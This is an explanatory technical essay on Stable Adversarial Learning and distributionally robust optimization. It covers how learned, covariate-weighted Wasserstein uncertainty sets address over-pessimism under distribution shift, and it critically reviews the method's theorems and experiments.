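# Peng Cui's work on stable adversarial and distributionally robust learning

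## Distributionally robust optimization and the problem of oversized uncertainty sets

Peng Cui, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, studies how to train predictive models that keep working when new data differ from the training data. Cui's research programme, called stable learning, takes ideas from causal inference, the part of statistics that tries to separate causes from correlations, and applies them to ordinary prediction. The hope is to build models that stay accurate across settings and whose outputs people can more easily explain and check for fairness. The tutorial *Causal Inference and Stable Learning*, given at the International Conference on Machine Learning, had much the same aim.

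Jiashuo Liu, from the same department, is the first author of the papers that connect this programme to distributionally robust optimization. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2020) motivate the work in *Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts* by pointing to medical diagnosis, criminal justice and autonomous driving, where a model has to cope with data unlike anything in its training set.

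The usual way to fit a model is empirical risk minimization (ERM). A loss function ℓ gives each prediction a score, higher for worse errors, and ERM picks the parameters θ that make the average loss over the N training examples as small as possible:

minimize over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here x is the input variables, or covariates, and y is the target. ERM makes sense if future examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. Often they don't, and the difference is called distribution shift. ERM does not protect against it, because it uses any correlation that lowers the training loss, including correlations that hold only where the data came from.

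In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network they trained by ERM classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

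Liu and colleagues use the same bird problem to introduce the distinction on which their method rests. They assume that the data come from several environments, each a part of the data collected under one set of conditions and with its own distribution. They then divide the covariates into two kinds. Stable covariates, S, keep the same relation to the target in every environment: a webbed foot indicates a waterbird anywhere. Unstable covariates, V, do not: water in the background indicates a waterbird only where the photographer found most waterbirds at sea. Formally, they assume that in every environment

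E[Y | S = s, V = v] = E[Y | S = s],

and that the right-hand side is the same function everywhere. So V adds nothing to the best average prediction once S is fully available. V can still look very useful in training, for instance when the model class is too simple to extract everything that S has to offer.

### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the average over the training data with a worst case over many distributions. Write P₀ for the training distribution, D for some measure of distance between distributions, and ρ for the radius, the greatest distance allowed. The objective is then

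minimize over θ: sup { E_Q[ℓ(θ; X, Y)] : D(Q, P₀) ≤ ρ }

For each candidate θ, the inner maximization finds the distribution Q within distance ρ of the training distribution on which θ has the highest expected loss. The outer minimization picks the θ for which this worst-case loss is lowest. The uncertainty set is the set of all distributions within this distance. At ρ = 0 it contains only the training distribution, and DRO is the same as ERM. The main attraction of DRO is that the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the expected loss in deployment if the uncertainty set contains the deployment distribution.

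The choice of D determines which distributions the uncertainty set contains, and two families of distance dominate the literature. One is the Wasserstein distance, the minimum total cost of moving probability mass to turn one distribution into another. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare it to the least effort needed to turn one pile of dirt into another. The transport cost c(z, z′) is the cost of moving one unit of mass from z to z′, which in the simplest case is the ordinary distance between the two points. A Wasserstein uncertainty set therefore contains distributions with points where there were no training points. The radius ρ limits only the average movement. With 100 training points and ρ = 0.1, the worst case may shift every point by 0.1, or leave 99 of them alone and shift one by 10.

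An f-divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) or chi-squared divergence, compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same points. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain that for such divergences the uncertainty set around a finite training sample contains only distributions on the sample's own points. DRO of this kind therefore reweights the training examples but never adds new ones. In the bird data, it can give the 56 waterbirds on land much more weight, but it cannot produce a waterbird in a car park if no training image has one.

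### Why a large set produces a poor model

To protect against a real shift, the uncertainty set must be large enough to contain the shifted distribution. Liu and colleagues argue that a set this large usually also contains implausible distributions. Because DRO considers only the worst distribution in the set, one of these can determine the model and make it too pessimistic. In the extreme case, the classifier assigns equal probability to every class. Sagawa and colleagues had already criticized divergence sets for this, saying they can lead to "overly pessimistic models".

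In the bird data, 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. Suppose that the proportion rises to half when the model is used. The smallest KL radius that admits this shift is about 1.54. But a KL set of that radius also admits every distribution that puts equal weight on any 1,031 training images and none on the rest. One of these consists of the 1,031 images on which the current model does worst, whatever they have in common, even if it is bad labels. Noisy examples are a separate cause of over-pessimism, which Cui's group took up later.

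For Wasserstein sets the effect is easiest to see in linear regression. Take a model that predicts y as θᵀx, use the absolute error |y − θᵀx| as the loss, and hold the labels fixed by making it infinitely costly to change y. Moving an input by Δ changes the prediction by θᵀΔ, so it raises the loss by at most ‖θ‖ · ‖Δ‖. The average length of these moves cannot exceed ρ, and therefore the average loss cannot rise by more than ρ‖θ‖. The worst case does reach this ceiling: move every point a distance ρ along the direction of θ, on whichever side takes the prediction further from the label. Hence

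worst-case loss = (1/N) Σᵢ |yᵢ − θᵀxᵢ| + ρ‖θ‖

Kuhn and colleagues give the general result, which covers any convex loss of bounded steepness and replaces ‖θ‖ with the norm dual to the one that measures transport. (The two norms are the same for Euclidean distance.) In this setting, Wasserstein DRO minimizes average loss plus a penalty on large coefficients. Statisticians have long used such penalties to curb overfitting, and *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) derives several of the classical ones from Wasserstein DRO. A small radius may well improve a model just by reducing overfitting.

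Raising ρ to cover a real shift creates a problem. The penalty depends only on the size of the coefficients. A constructed example has one stable covariate S, one unstable covariate V, and only three predictors to choose from.

| Predictor | Coefficients on (S, V) | Training loss | Worst-case loss | At ρ = 1 | At ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 + 2ρ | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.6 + ρ | 1.6 | 2.6 |
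| C | (0, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Predictor A uses only the stable covariate and is the one we would want in a new environment. B uses only the unstable covariate, which happens to track the target closely in the training data. C ignores both. At ρ = 0, which is ERM, B has the lowest loss. B remains best until its loss, 0.6 + ρ, reaches C's loss of 2.0 at ρ = 1.4, and C is best beyond that. A is never best because 1.0 + 2ρ is larger than 0.6 + ρ at every radius, so increasing the radius only replaces the misleading B with the uninformative C.

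DRO would do better with other numbers. If A needed a coefficient of only 1 and B needed 2, with the same training losses, A would be the best choice for any ρ between 0.4 and 1.0. But this would be due to A's small coefficient, since the penalty does not measure stability. In a full regression, where the coefficients can take any value, the same effect is gradual. Liu and colleagues report that in a simulated regression, Wasserstein DRO shrank the coefficients on S and V together as they increased the radius.

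The worst-case distributions can also be unrealistic, because they change the inputs but keep the labels fixed. This is realistic for an unstable covariate such as the background, since a waterbird is still a waterbird when the background changes from sea to forest. But if a stable covariate changes, so that the bird itself has the beak and feet of a landbird, the label should change too. Liu and colleagues make this point in defence of their own approach. Perturbing the stable covariates S while holding the label Y fixed breaks the relation that the model should learn, and training on such data makes the model rely less on S.

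They argue that the uncertainty set has the wrong shape as well as the wrong size. An ordinary Wasserstein ball extends equally far in all directions, while real shifts occur mostly along unstable covariates. In the extended version of the work, *Distributionally Robust Learning with Stable Adversarial Training* (2021), Liu, Shen and colleagues look for the smallest set that is likely to contain future shifts. Their method, Stable Adversarial Learning, learns a separate weight for each covariate in the Wasserstein distance.

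The penalty formula doesn't apply unchanged to every model. With squared error and the matching version of the Wasserstein distance, the worst-case loss becomes the square of (root mean squared error + ρ‖θ‖), so the argument still holds. For more flexible models, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) points out, the exact formula generally fails, though there is still a connection with how steeply the loss changes as the inputs change. The claim that DRO shrinks both useful and misleading dependence in a deep network is a reasonable extrapolation from the linear case, but the formula does not prove it.

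### Earlier critics

Frogner, Claici and colleagues found these sets too large before Liu and colleagues did. In *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally-Robust Learning* (2019), they trained a Wasserstein-robust logistic regression on 20 labelled examples from a breast-cancer dataset and varied the radius. They tracked the model's confidence, meaning the larger of its two class probabilities. Even its highest confidence on any input fell to 0.5 at a radius far smaller than the distance between the training sample and the test set. The radius that gave the best predictions was only about 1% of that distance. The guarantee therefore required a radius at which the classifier could not tell the two classes apart.

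In their account, the problem arises even without a distribution shift. Twenty examples represent the distribution that produced them poorly, so even the true distribution is far from the sample in Wasserstein distance. By the bounds that Kuhn and colleagues review, halving the radius needed to cover the true distribution takes roughly 2ᵐ times as many examples when there are m variables, or about a thousand times as many for ten variables. But they add that covering the true distribution is sufficient for a performance guarantee, not necessary, and that a much smaller radius will do under suitable conditions. This partly answers the objection when training and test data share a source. It doesn't help much against a real shift, because a larger sample gets closer to the training distribution, not to the one the model will face.

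Frogner and colleagues propose using unlabelled data to discard implausible distributions from the Wasserstein ball. They keep only those whose inputs follow the distribution of a large unlabelled sample and whose class proportions fall within set limits. Across 14 datasets, this often gave useful classifiers with meaningful guarantees where the ordinary method gave neither. However, the method requires unlabelled examples from the distribution of interest. Liu and colleagues want robustness in environments from which they have no data yet, so they seek extra information in the differences between several labelled training environments.

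Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, studied f-divergence sets and found that ranking classifiers by worst-case error rate is the same as ranking them by ordinary error rate. The error rate, by which classifiers are ultimately judged, counts each example as either right or wrong, so the worst reweighting moves as much weight as the radius allows onto the misclassified examples. A classifier with a higher training error starts with more weight on those examples, so its worst-case error is also higher, as long as the radius is too small for the worst case to reach 100%. A classifier that gets 1% of the images wrong, all of them waterbirds on land, therefore ranks above one that gets 2% wrong spread evenly over all groups.

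Hu and colleagues extend the result to the smoother substitutes for the error rate that people use in practice, such as the logistic loss. With unlimited data and an unrestricted class of models, f-divergence DRO can return the same classifier as ordinary training, which is optimal for the training distribution. With finite data and a single real-valued output, any solution it reaches is also a solution of ERM with a steeper loss that is more sensitive to outliers.

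Hu and colleagues call this outcome "too pessimistic", and Liu and colleagues cite it alongside Frogner's. The two failures differ, however. Frogner's classifier is too conservative to give a definite answer, while Hu's gives the same answers as a model trained without regard to distribution shift, so it isn't conservative enough. In both cases the uncertainty set is too flexible. Reducing the radius does not fix Hu's classifier, because the ranking by error rate stays the same. Hu and colleagues instead restrict the reweightings the set can contain by building in assumptions about the structure of the shift.

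## How Stable Adversarial Learning shapes the uncertainty set

Stable Adversarial Learning (SAL) builds on the distinction between stable covariates S and unstable covariates V. The algorithm has to infer which covariates are stable from training data that gives each example's label and environment.

The assumption that V adds nothing once S is known concerns only the average of Y. The noise around that average may differ between environments, which matters for one of the theorems. The assumption fails when V is a consequence of Y and S does not fully determine Y. For example, of two patients with the same risk factors, the one with a cough is more likely to have a lung disease, so the cough adds information even if its link to the disease varies between hospitals. Liu and colleagues generate V from Y in two of their simulations. In the simpler one, the violation is slight, since the best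 predictor using both S and V in the larger training environment would give V a coefficient of at most about 0.09. In general, though, a model that ignores V may lose some accuracy in exchange for stability.

### The weighted transport cost

SAL keeps the Wasserstein form of DRO and changes the price of moving a data point. Each covariate j gets a weight wⱼ, and moving an input from x to x′ costs

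c_w(x, x′) = ‖w ⊙ (x − x′)‖² = Σⱼ wⱼ² (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²

where ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Changing a label costs infinitely much. Because of the square, a covariate with weight 10 costs 100 times as much to move a given distance as a covariate with weight 1. A high weight therefore protects a covariate from perturbation. Ideally, S would get very high weights and V would get weights close to 1.

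Every weight must be at least 1, and the smallest must equal 1. Without the second condition, the algorithm could remove robustness by raising all the weights together, since multiplying every weight by 10 has the same effect as dividing the radius by 100. But the condition also leaves at least one covariate fully exposed to perturbation, even if all of them are stable.

The infinite cost on labels comes from Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, who used it to restrict perturbations to the inputs. Because no label can change, every distribution in the uncertainty set has the same proportion of each label as the training data, so a new region where waterbirds are twice as common lies outside the set at any radius. Liu and colleagues do not discuss this consequence.

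In the three-predictor example, equal weights never favoured predictor A, which uses only the stable covariate. Now put a weight of 10 on S and leave V at 1. Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues (2025), in *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets*, give the penalty formula for absolute error and a weighted distance. With fixed labels and one weight per covariate, it becomes

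worst-case loss = average loss + ρ √(θ_S²/w_S² + θ_V²/w_V²)

(This uses the plain weighted distance, as the example did before. SAL squares it, which changes the numbers but not the principle.)

| Predictor | Coefficients on (S, V) | Worst-case loss | At ρ = 0.25 | At ρ = 2 | At ρ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 1.0 + 0.2ρ | 1.05 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.6 + ρ | 0.85 | 2.6 | 6.6 |
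| C | (0, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A is now best for any ρ between 0.5 and 5. Below 0.5 the misleading B is still best, and above 5 the uninformative C is best again, so the weights don't eliminate over-pessimism but make it start at a larger ρ. With a general weight k on S, A is best between 0.4k/(k − 2) and k/2. That range is empty unless k exceeds 2.8, so a mild preference for the stable covariate would not make A best at any ρ here.

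### The training loop

SAL learns the weights and the model together by alternating between them. All weights start at 1, which makes the initial problem ordinary Wasserstein DRO.

Each round begins with the perturbation of the inputs. Finding the worst distribution within a fixed radius is intractable for most models, so Liu and colleagues follow Sinha and colleagues in replacing the radius with a price λ. For each training example, the algorithm looks for the input x̃ that maximizes

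ℓ(θ; x̃, y) − λ c_w(x̃, x)

SAL searches for the worst perturbation x̃ by starting at the original input x and taking a fixed number of small gradient ascent steps. A high λ penalizes movement more, which keeps x̃ close to x. Sinha and colleagues showed that for a smooth loss and a large enough λ, the loss minus the penalty has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. Their result should carry over to SAL, because weights of at least 1 only make the penalty steeper. The result doesn't cover ReLU networks, whose slope changes abruptly and for which finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard.

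Suppose a linear model has coefficients 2 on S and 1 on V and uses squared error, and its prediction for one training example is 1 too low. The weights are again 10 and 1, and λ is 2.04 to keep the arithmetic simple. The peak is where S falls by 0.02 and V falls by 1. This lowers the prediction by another 1.04, nearly all of it because of V, and raises the squared error from 1 to about 4.16. With equal weights, S would move twice as far as V because its coefficient is twice as large, though λ would have to be higher for a peak to exist.

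The algorithm then takes one gradient step on θ to reduce the loss on the perturbed inputs, which keep their original labels. It repeats the perturbation and the step on θ several times, starting each perturbation from the original data.

Next comes the update of w. Write Lᵉ for the average loss in environment e. The weights should minimize

R = (mean of Lᵉ over the training environments) + α · (largest Lᵉ − smallest Lᵉ)

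The mean weights every environment equally, regardless of how many examples each contributes. The second term penalizes a model that does much better in one environment than in another, and α sets the strength of this penalty.

Suppose the data in the example come from two equally large environments. A's loss is 1.0 in both, while B's is 0.1 in the first and 1.1 in the second, because the relation between V and the target has changed. R is 1.0 for A and 0.6 + α for B, so it is lower for A, the stable predictor, once α exceeds 0.4. C also has no gap between environments, but its mean loss is 2.0, so its R is always higher than A's.

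Finally, the algorithm projects w back onto the permitted weights, moving it to the nearest permitted point. It raises any weight below 1 to 1, and if all of them are above 1, it lowers the smallest to 1. The next round starts from these weights.

### How the algorithm finds a gradient for the weights

The weights do not appear in the formula for R. They affect it only indirectly, by changing the perturbed inputs X̃, on which the algorithm then trains θ. Liu and colleagues therefore use the chain rule:

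∂R/∂w = ∂R/∂θ · ∂θ/∂X̃ · ∂X̃/∂w

From right to left, the factors are the effect of the weights on the perturbed inputs, of those inputs on the coefficients, and of the coefficients on R. A higher weight on V makes V move less during the perturbation, so the model learns to rely on it more. If that widens the gap between environments enough, R rises, and the update lowers the weight on V.

∂R/∂θ is an ordinary gradient. The other two factors depend on all the small steps that produced X̃ and θ. An exact calculation would track how a change at one step alters every later step. Liu and colleagues instead add up the direct effect of each step and ignore its effect on later steps.

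The paper's printed formula for ∂X̃/∂w also appears to lack a factor of 2w, which comes from differentiating w². Because the factor is positive, omitting it would not by itself reverse the direction of any weight's update. It would distort the relative sizes of the updates, however, since the factor is 2 for a weight of 1 and 20 for a weight of 10.

Stable Adversarial Learning tested its approximate gradient by comparing how much R fell after a step along it and after an equally long step in a random direction. The approximate gradient did better in 99.4% of 1,000 runs. This is an easy test to pass, because in many dimensions almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the true gradient and hardly changes R.

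For small steps, how accurate a direction must be to beat 99.4% of random ones depends on the number of covariates. With two, it must lie within about one degree of the true gradient. With 10, as in several of Liu and colleagues' simulations, it can be 44 degrees off and achieve only 72% of the possible reduction in R. With 100, a quarter of the possible reduction is enough. The result indicates that the approximate gradient usually points downhill, but it is weak evidence for the "high precision" they describe, and it does not show where the weights end up after many rounds. A more direct check would be to change one weight slightly, retrain the model, and compare the measured change in R with the predicted one.

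### The radius of the guarantee

Liu and colleagues support the method with several theorems. The objections raised here to those theorems come from working through the printed proofs, not from a published critique.

SAL uses a penalty λ in place of a radius. It still guards against every distribution within some distance of the training data, but the calculation determines that distance. Let P* be the distribution of the perturbed examples and ρ̂ the average distance the examples were moved. If the perturbations are true maxima, no distribution within ρ̂ of the training data gives the model a higher loss than P*, because a worse distribution at no greater distance would have scored higher in the maximization.

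In the extended version, the last equality of this theorem gives the worst-case loss as the average loss under P* plus λρ̂. The λρ̂ term seems to be a mistake. In the one-example calculation, the weighted squared distance moved is ρ̂ = (10 × 0.02)² + 1² = 1.04, so the penalty λρ̂ is about 2.12. Subtracting this penalty from the loss after perturbation, 4.16, gives the penalized value, 2.04. Adding it back once gives the worst-case loss of 4.16, but the printed equality adds it twice and gives 6.28. Sinha and colleagues have the same result without the extra term, and the guarantee is unaffected.

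The more serious limitation is that users don't set the radius ρ̂ in advance. It depends on λ, the data, and the current θ and w, so it changes throughout training. To get protection up to a particular radius, users have to try different values of λ and check the resulting radius. If gradient ascent stops short of the true maximum, the loss on the perturbed examples may also understate the worst-case loss.

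Liu and colleagues add a bound that extends the guarantee from the training sample to the underlying distribution, with an extra term for the complexity of the model class. The bound treats the weights w as fixed, but SAL learns them from the same sample. A strict version would have to hold for all permitted weights at once, and its extra term would presumably be larger.

### Whether a smaller set is a better one

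Liu and colleagues present the compactness theorem as their main theoretical contribution. It states that SAL's uncertainty set lies strictly inside the ordinary Wasserstein set of the same radius if at least one weight exceeds 1. SAL's set still extends as far as the ordinary set along the covariates with weight 1.

Every weight is at least 1, so no move has a lower cost than under the ordinary cost function. Any distribution within SAL's budget was therefore already in the original set. SAL's set is strictly smaller if some distribution on the edge of the original set involves moving a protected covariate, because the higher cost of that move puts the distribution over the budget.

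The argument does not depend on stability, environments or the target, so it works equally well if the algorithm protects the wrong covariates. In the three-predictor example, if V has the weight of 10 and S stays at 1, the set is again strictly smaller than the original. But the worst-case loss of B, the misleading predictor, is now 0.6 + 0.1ρ, and B stays best up to a radius of 14, ten times the 1.4 under equal weights.

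The theorem therefore cannot show that SAL's uncertainty set is more realistic. Any gain in realism has to come from the choice of weights, which depends on R and the training environments. This doesn't affect the intuitive argument for protecting S.

Like SAL, the method of Ohnemus and colleagues learns the shape of a Wasserstein set, but it chooses the shape that gives the lowest worst-case loss. They require the set to contain the true distribution with high probability, which they estimate by resampling the data. When they dropped this requirement in a portfolio experiment, the set could shrink so far that it excluded the true distribution. SAL has no such requirement. It does not directly reward a small set, and one covariate always remains exposed to perturbation, but neither feature ensures that the set contains the distribution the model will be used on.

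### When the unstable coefficients vanish

For linear regression, the extended version adds a theorem about the choice of weights. In it, δS is the most that any environment's loss can fall when its best model may use V as well as S. δV is a lower bound on instability, meaning that every linear model that uses V has losses that differ by more than δV between some pair of training environments. By the theorem, if α > δS/δV, the model that minimizes R gives V a coefficient of zero.

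The theorem holds because using V lowers average loss by at most δS but adds more than αδV to R through the gap. In the example, B's largest reduction in loss relative to A is 0.9, in the first environment, and its gap is 1.0. To satisfy the theorem's condition, α must therefore be a little over 0.9. The true threshold was 0.4, so the condition is stricter than necessary here, as one would expect from a general bound.

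The assumption about δV is demanding because the training environments must reveal every possible use of V. If both sets of bird photographs come from places where waterbirds appear over water, a model that relies on the water does equally well in both, and R provides no basis for protecting the bird and exposing the background. Even when V does change, two environments will rarely be enough. If one model that uses V does worse in the first environment and another does worse in the second, some mixture of the two usually has equal losses in both environments, so its gap is zero.

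The assumption also has a problem. If we gradually reduce the coefficient on V to zero in any model that uses V, the gap must stay above δV until the coefficient reaches zero. Since the losses change continuously, the stable model that remains must also have a gap of at least δV. But the argument for the theorem seems to need a stable model with no gap, because it treats the whole gap as a penalty for using V. Liu and colleagues describe this part as easy to prove and give no further steps.

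A stable predictor can easily have a gap too, since the noise in Y may differ between environments. Suppose the first environment is noisier, so that A's losses are 1.2 and 0.8 instead of 1.0 and 1.0. Then A's R is 1.0 + 0.4α, and A is best only if α is between about 0.67 and 2.5. Above 2.5, C has a lower R because its losses, though high, are the same in every environment. If A's losses are 1.5 and 0.5, its R is 1.0 + α, which is higher than B's 0.6 + α for every α. A theorem that allowed for such noise would have to compare each model's gap with the stable model's, and it might also need an upper limit on α.

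The rest of the theorem concerns fitting θ once the weights are set. It lets ρ grow without limit, keeps the weight on V at 1, and makes the weight on S grow faster than ρ². By the penalty formula, the penalty for using V then grows without limit while the penalty for using S goes to zero, so the worst-case solution approaches the best model based on S alone. The formula printed in the paper has w where the stated cost function gives w², but the conclusion still holds with w². In that case, the weight on S only needs to grow faster than ρ.

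This matches the three-predictor example, where A's range ended at k/2, so a larger radius required a larger weight on S. But the result assumes suitable weights. It does not show that the training loop, which starts with every weight at 1 and follows an approximate gradient, will reach them.

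## Stable Adversarial Learning in experiments and beside other learned distances

To test whether SAL finds useful weights in practice, Liu and colleagues start with a regression small enough to follow each coefficient. The target Y is 5S + S² plus a little noise, and the unstable covariate is V = αY + noise. The training data contain 180 points with α = 1 and 20 points with α = −0.1. The test environments use nine values of α between −2 and 2.

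A linear model cannot represent the S² term, but V contains Y and so partly makes up for this while α stays near 1. Relying on V is dangerous when α changes. If we ignore S² and the noise, the model 3S + 0.4V correctly predicts 5S when α = 1, but predicts −S when α = −2. ERM gave V a large coefficient and predicted poorly under shift. As ρ grew from 0 to 20, Wasserstein DRO shrank both coefficients. Its errors became more even across environments, but its mean error was much higher than ERM's. SAL gradually reduced the coefficient on V and hardly changed the one on S, and at ρ = 20 it had the lowest and steadiest errors.

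Under squared distance, a radius of 20 is too large in that it lets every point move about 4.5 units, at least six times the standard deviation of S. It is also too small to reach the most extreme test environment, α = −2. Going from α = 1 to α = −2 moves V by 3Y, and the mean of (3Y)² is about 58 or 120, depending on whether the 0.5 given for the spread of S is a standard deviation or a variance. So if SAL does well at α = −2, the reason is its small coefficient on V, not the worst-case guarantee.

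### Selection bias

In the next simulation, the link between V and the target comes from the way the data are collected. Liu and colleagues generate V independently of everything else and then keep each candidate point with probability

|r|^(−5 |f(S) − sign(r) · V|)

where f(S) is the target without its noise. At r = 2, a point whose V lies 0.2 from f(S) survives with probability 1/2, and a point whose V lies 1 away survives with probability 1/32. A larger |r| makes the correlation stronger, and a negative r reverses it. In the main setting, 1,900 training points have r = 2.0 and 100 have r = −1.1. The ten test environments run from r = −3 to r = 3.

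The comparison includes invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method for finding a single predictor that is optimal in every training environment. Each cell below gives the mean error across the test environments, followed by the standard deviation.

| Method | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 2.0, three selected unstable covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.484 / 0.058 | 0.572 / 0.140 | 0.466 / 0.105 |
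| Wasserstein DRO | 0.482 / 0.044 | 0.532 / 0.112 | 0.459 / 0.095 |
| IRM | 0.475 / 0.014 | 0.477 / 0.015 | 0.458 / 0.008 |
| SAL | 0.450 / 0.019 | 0.452 / 0.017 | 0.411 / 0.015 |

SAL has the lowest mean error throughout, and IRM has the smallest spread. At r = 2.0, Wasserstein DRO achieves a third of SAL's improvement over ERM, while IRM, which has no uncertainty set, achieves almost four fifths. The last column is better evidence for SAL, because when the selection acts on three unstable covariates instead of one, IRM barely improves on ERM's mean error, while SAL lowers it by 0.055.

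### Unstable covariates caused by the target

In the anti-causal test, Y causes V. The noise in V grows from 0.2 to 1.0 over three training environments and from 3 to 15 over seven test environments, so V becomes steadily less informative. Liu and colleagues reported the following average errors over 15 runs with five stable and five unstable covariates.

| Method | Environment 1 (training) | Environment 3 (training) | Environment 4 (test) | Environment 10 (test) |
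|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.281 | 0.341 | 0.461 | 0.824 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.282 | 0.399 | 0.599 | 1.165 |
| IRM | 0.287 | 0.329 | 0.345 | 0.504 |
| SAL | 0.324 | 0.331 | 0.357 | 0.458 |

SAL's stability lowers its performance in environment 1, where V is a good predictor and every other method uses it. IRM still slightly outperforms SAL in environment 4, and SAL leads clearly only from environment 6 onwards.

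Liu and colleagues describe SAL's performance as nearly uniform, which is generous for this setting, where its error rises from 0.357 to 0.458 across the seven test environments. According to the extended version, the stable covariates have the same distribution in all seven, so a model that ignored V would have the same error in each. SAL must therefore still be using V. The description is accurate for the setting with nine stable covariates and one unstable one, where SAL's test error stays between 0.284 and 0.294, while IRM's reaches 0.394 and ERM's 0.580.

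### The confidence test

To measure over-pessimism directly, Liu and colleagues turned the selection-bias problem into a binary classification task. The table gives each model's accuracy and average confidence, where a confidence of 0.5 means no preference between the two classes.

| Radius | Wasserstein DRO: accuracy | Wasserstein DRO: confidence | SAL: accuracy | SAL: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
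| 0.01 | 0.765 | 0.702 | 0.799 | 0.759 |
| 0.1 | 0.581 | 0.585 | 0.812 | 0.785 |
| 1 | 0.377 | 0.529 | 0.818 | 0.811 |
| 10 | 0.361 | 0.504 | 0.824 | 0.817 |

The same increase in radius that ruins the ordinary classifier slightly improves SAL's, which is the clearest evidence that the shape of the set matters.

The fall in confidence is expected from the penalty on coefficients, but the fall in accuracy is harder to explain. Liu and colleagues interpret it as random guessing, but random guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5, and the last Wasserstein DRO model's was 0.361. Simple shrinkage cannot explain it either, because dividing all the coefficients of a linear classifier by the same number leaves every predicted class unchanged. Either the relative sizes of the coefficients changed or some of them switched sign, and the paper does not explain why.

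### Houses, incomes and coloured digits

To test SAL on real data, Liu and colleagues predicted the prices of houses sold in King County, Washington, between May 2014 and May 2015. They used 17 variables and divided the houses by year of construction into six periods of about two decades. The two training environments were houses built in 1900–1909 and 1910–1919. SAL had the lowest mean error and the smallest spread across all periods. It beat the other methods from the third period on, but did worse than IRM and Wasserstein DRO in the first two. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this as a trade-off for robustness when the shift is slight. Because all the sales took place within about a year, the experiment tests how well a model trained on old houses predicts the prices of newer ones, but doesn't test predictions of future prices.

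The task in the Adult dataset is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Liu and colleagues split the data into ten environments by demographic attributes and trained on 693 people from one environment and 200 from another. SAL had the lowest error rate in almost all environments but did slightly worse in the first. Results for both datasets appear only in charts.

The conference paper also has an image task, which the extended version omits. Liu and colleagues coloured handwritten MNIST digits red or green, so that colour predicted the label in training and the opposite label in testing. They trained on 20,000 images from one environment and 500 from another. ERM scored 0.085, Wasserstein DRO 0.48, IRM 0.51 and SAL 0.57, where chance is 0.50. Because a fifth of the labels were also flipped at random, a classifier that identified every digit correctly would score about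 0.80 if the test labels are equally noisy. SAL therefore gained 7 of the 30 points available above chance.

Even this small gain is hard to interpret, because SAL and Wasserstein DRO used 128 features that a neural network had already extracted, while ERM and IRM trained the whole network end to end. The extracted features may well mix colour and shape, in which case no weighting of them can let the adversary perturb one without the other. The experiments do not include the waterbird photographs that motivate the method.

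### How fair the comparisons are

SAL and IRM use information about which environment each training point comes from, while ERM and Wasserstein DRO receive the same points in one pool. In the selection-bias test, the 100 points with the reversed correlation make up 5% of that pool, but they count for half of the mean loss in R, the objective that sets SAL's weights. SAL's advantage over Wasserstein DRO could therefore come from its better-shaped uncertainty set, the extra information, or both, and these experiments do not separate the two effects.

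One way to separate them would be to minimize R over the model's coefficients, with no perturbation and no uncertainty set. If that did as well as SAL, the learned distance would be unnecessary. Another natural baseline is Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues developed for the waterbird problem. It minimizes the loss of the worst group, and with environments as groups it would use the same labels as SAL. It might well have done worse than SAL, since it protects only against mixtures of the training environments and the tests go far beyond them. Liu and colleagues cite the work but do not run the method.

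The tuning also seems to have put Wasserstein DRO at a disadvantage. The grid of candidate radii starts at 1, although in the confidence test the ordinary classifier did best at 0.01 and had already failed at 1. In the anti-causal test above, Wasserstein DRO had a higher error than ERM in all ten environments. Since ERM is Wasserstein DRO with a radius of zero, a grid with very small radii would have contained a model about as good as ERM, and validation on data from the training environments would probably have selected it. Choosing that model would have cut the error in environment 10 from 1.165 to roughly 0.82, still far above SAL's 0.458. Liu and colleagues list search grids for their baselines but not for SAL's α and λ.

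Nearly all the precise numbers come from simulations with about ten covariates, which Liu and colleagues designed around a split between stable and unstable variables. They average over 10 or 15 runs but do not report how much the results varied between runs. This omission matters little for the large gaps to ERM but more for the 0.025 gap to IRM. The experiments are good evidence that SAL works when its assumptions roughly hold, but much weaker evidence about ordinary datasets, where nobody knows whether such a split exists.

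### Learning the cost from a single dataset

Before SAL, Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017) had already learned a transport cost from data in *Data-Driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They used metric learning, which fits a distance to examples of similar and dissimilar pairs. From neighbouring training points, they learned a distance that puts pairs with the same label close together and keeps pairs with different labels apart, and they used it as the transport cost.

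In the simplest case, the learned distance is defined by one positive number Λⱼ per covariate, which corresponds to SAL's squared weight wⱼ². For squared error, Blanchet and colleagues prove a penalty formula of the same form as SAL's, so a covariate that is harder to move, meaning one with a larger Λⱼ, again gets a smaller penalty.

The two methods differ in which covariates they protect. Metric learning heavily penalizes moving the covariates that separate the labels in the training data. If most waterbirds appear over water, the background gets a high weight, whereas SAL is meant to give it a low one. In the three-predictor example, this would resemble giving the weight of 10 to V instead of S. SAL's main novelty is using several environments to find which variables will keep predicting the target, since a single dataset shows only which ones predict it now.

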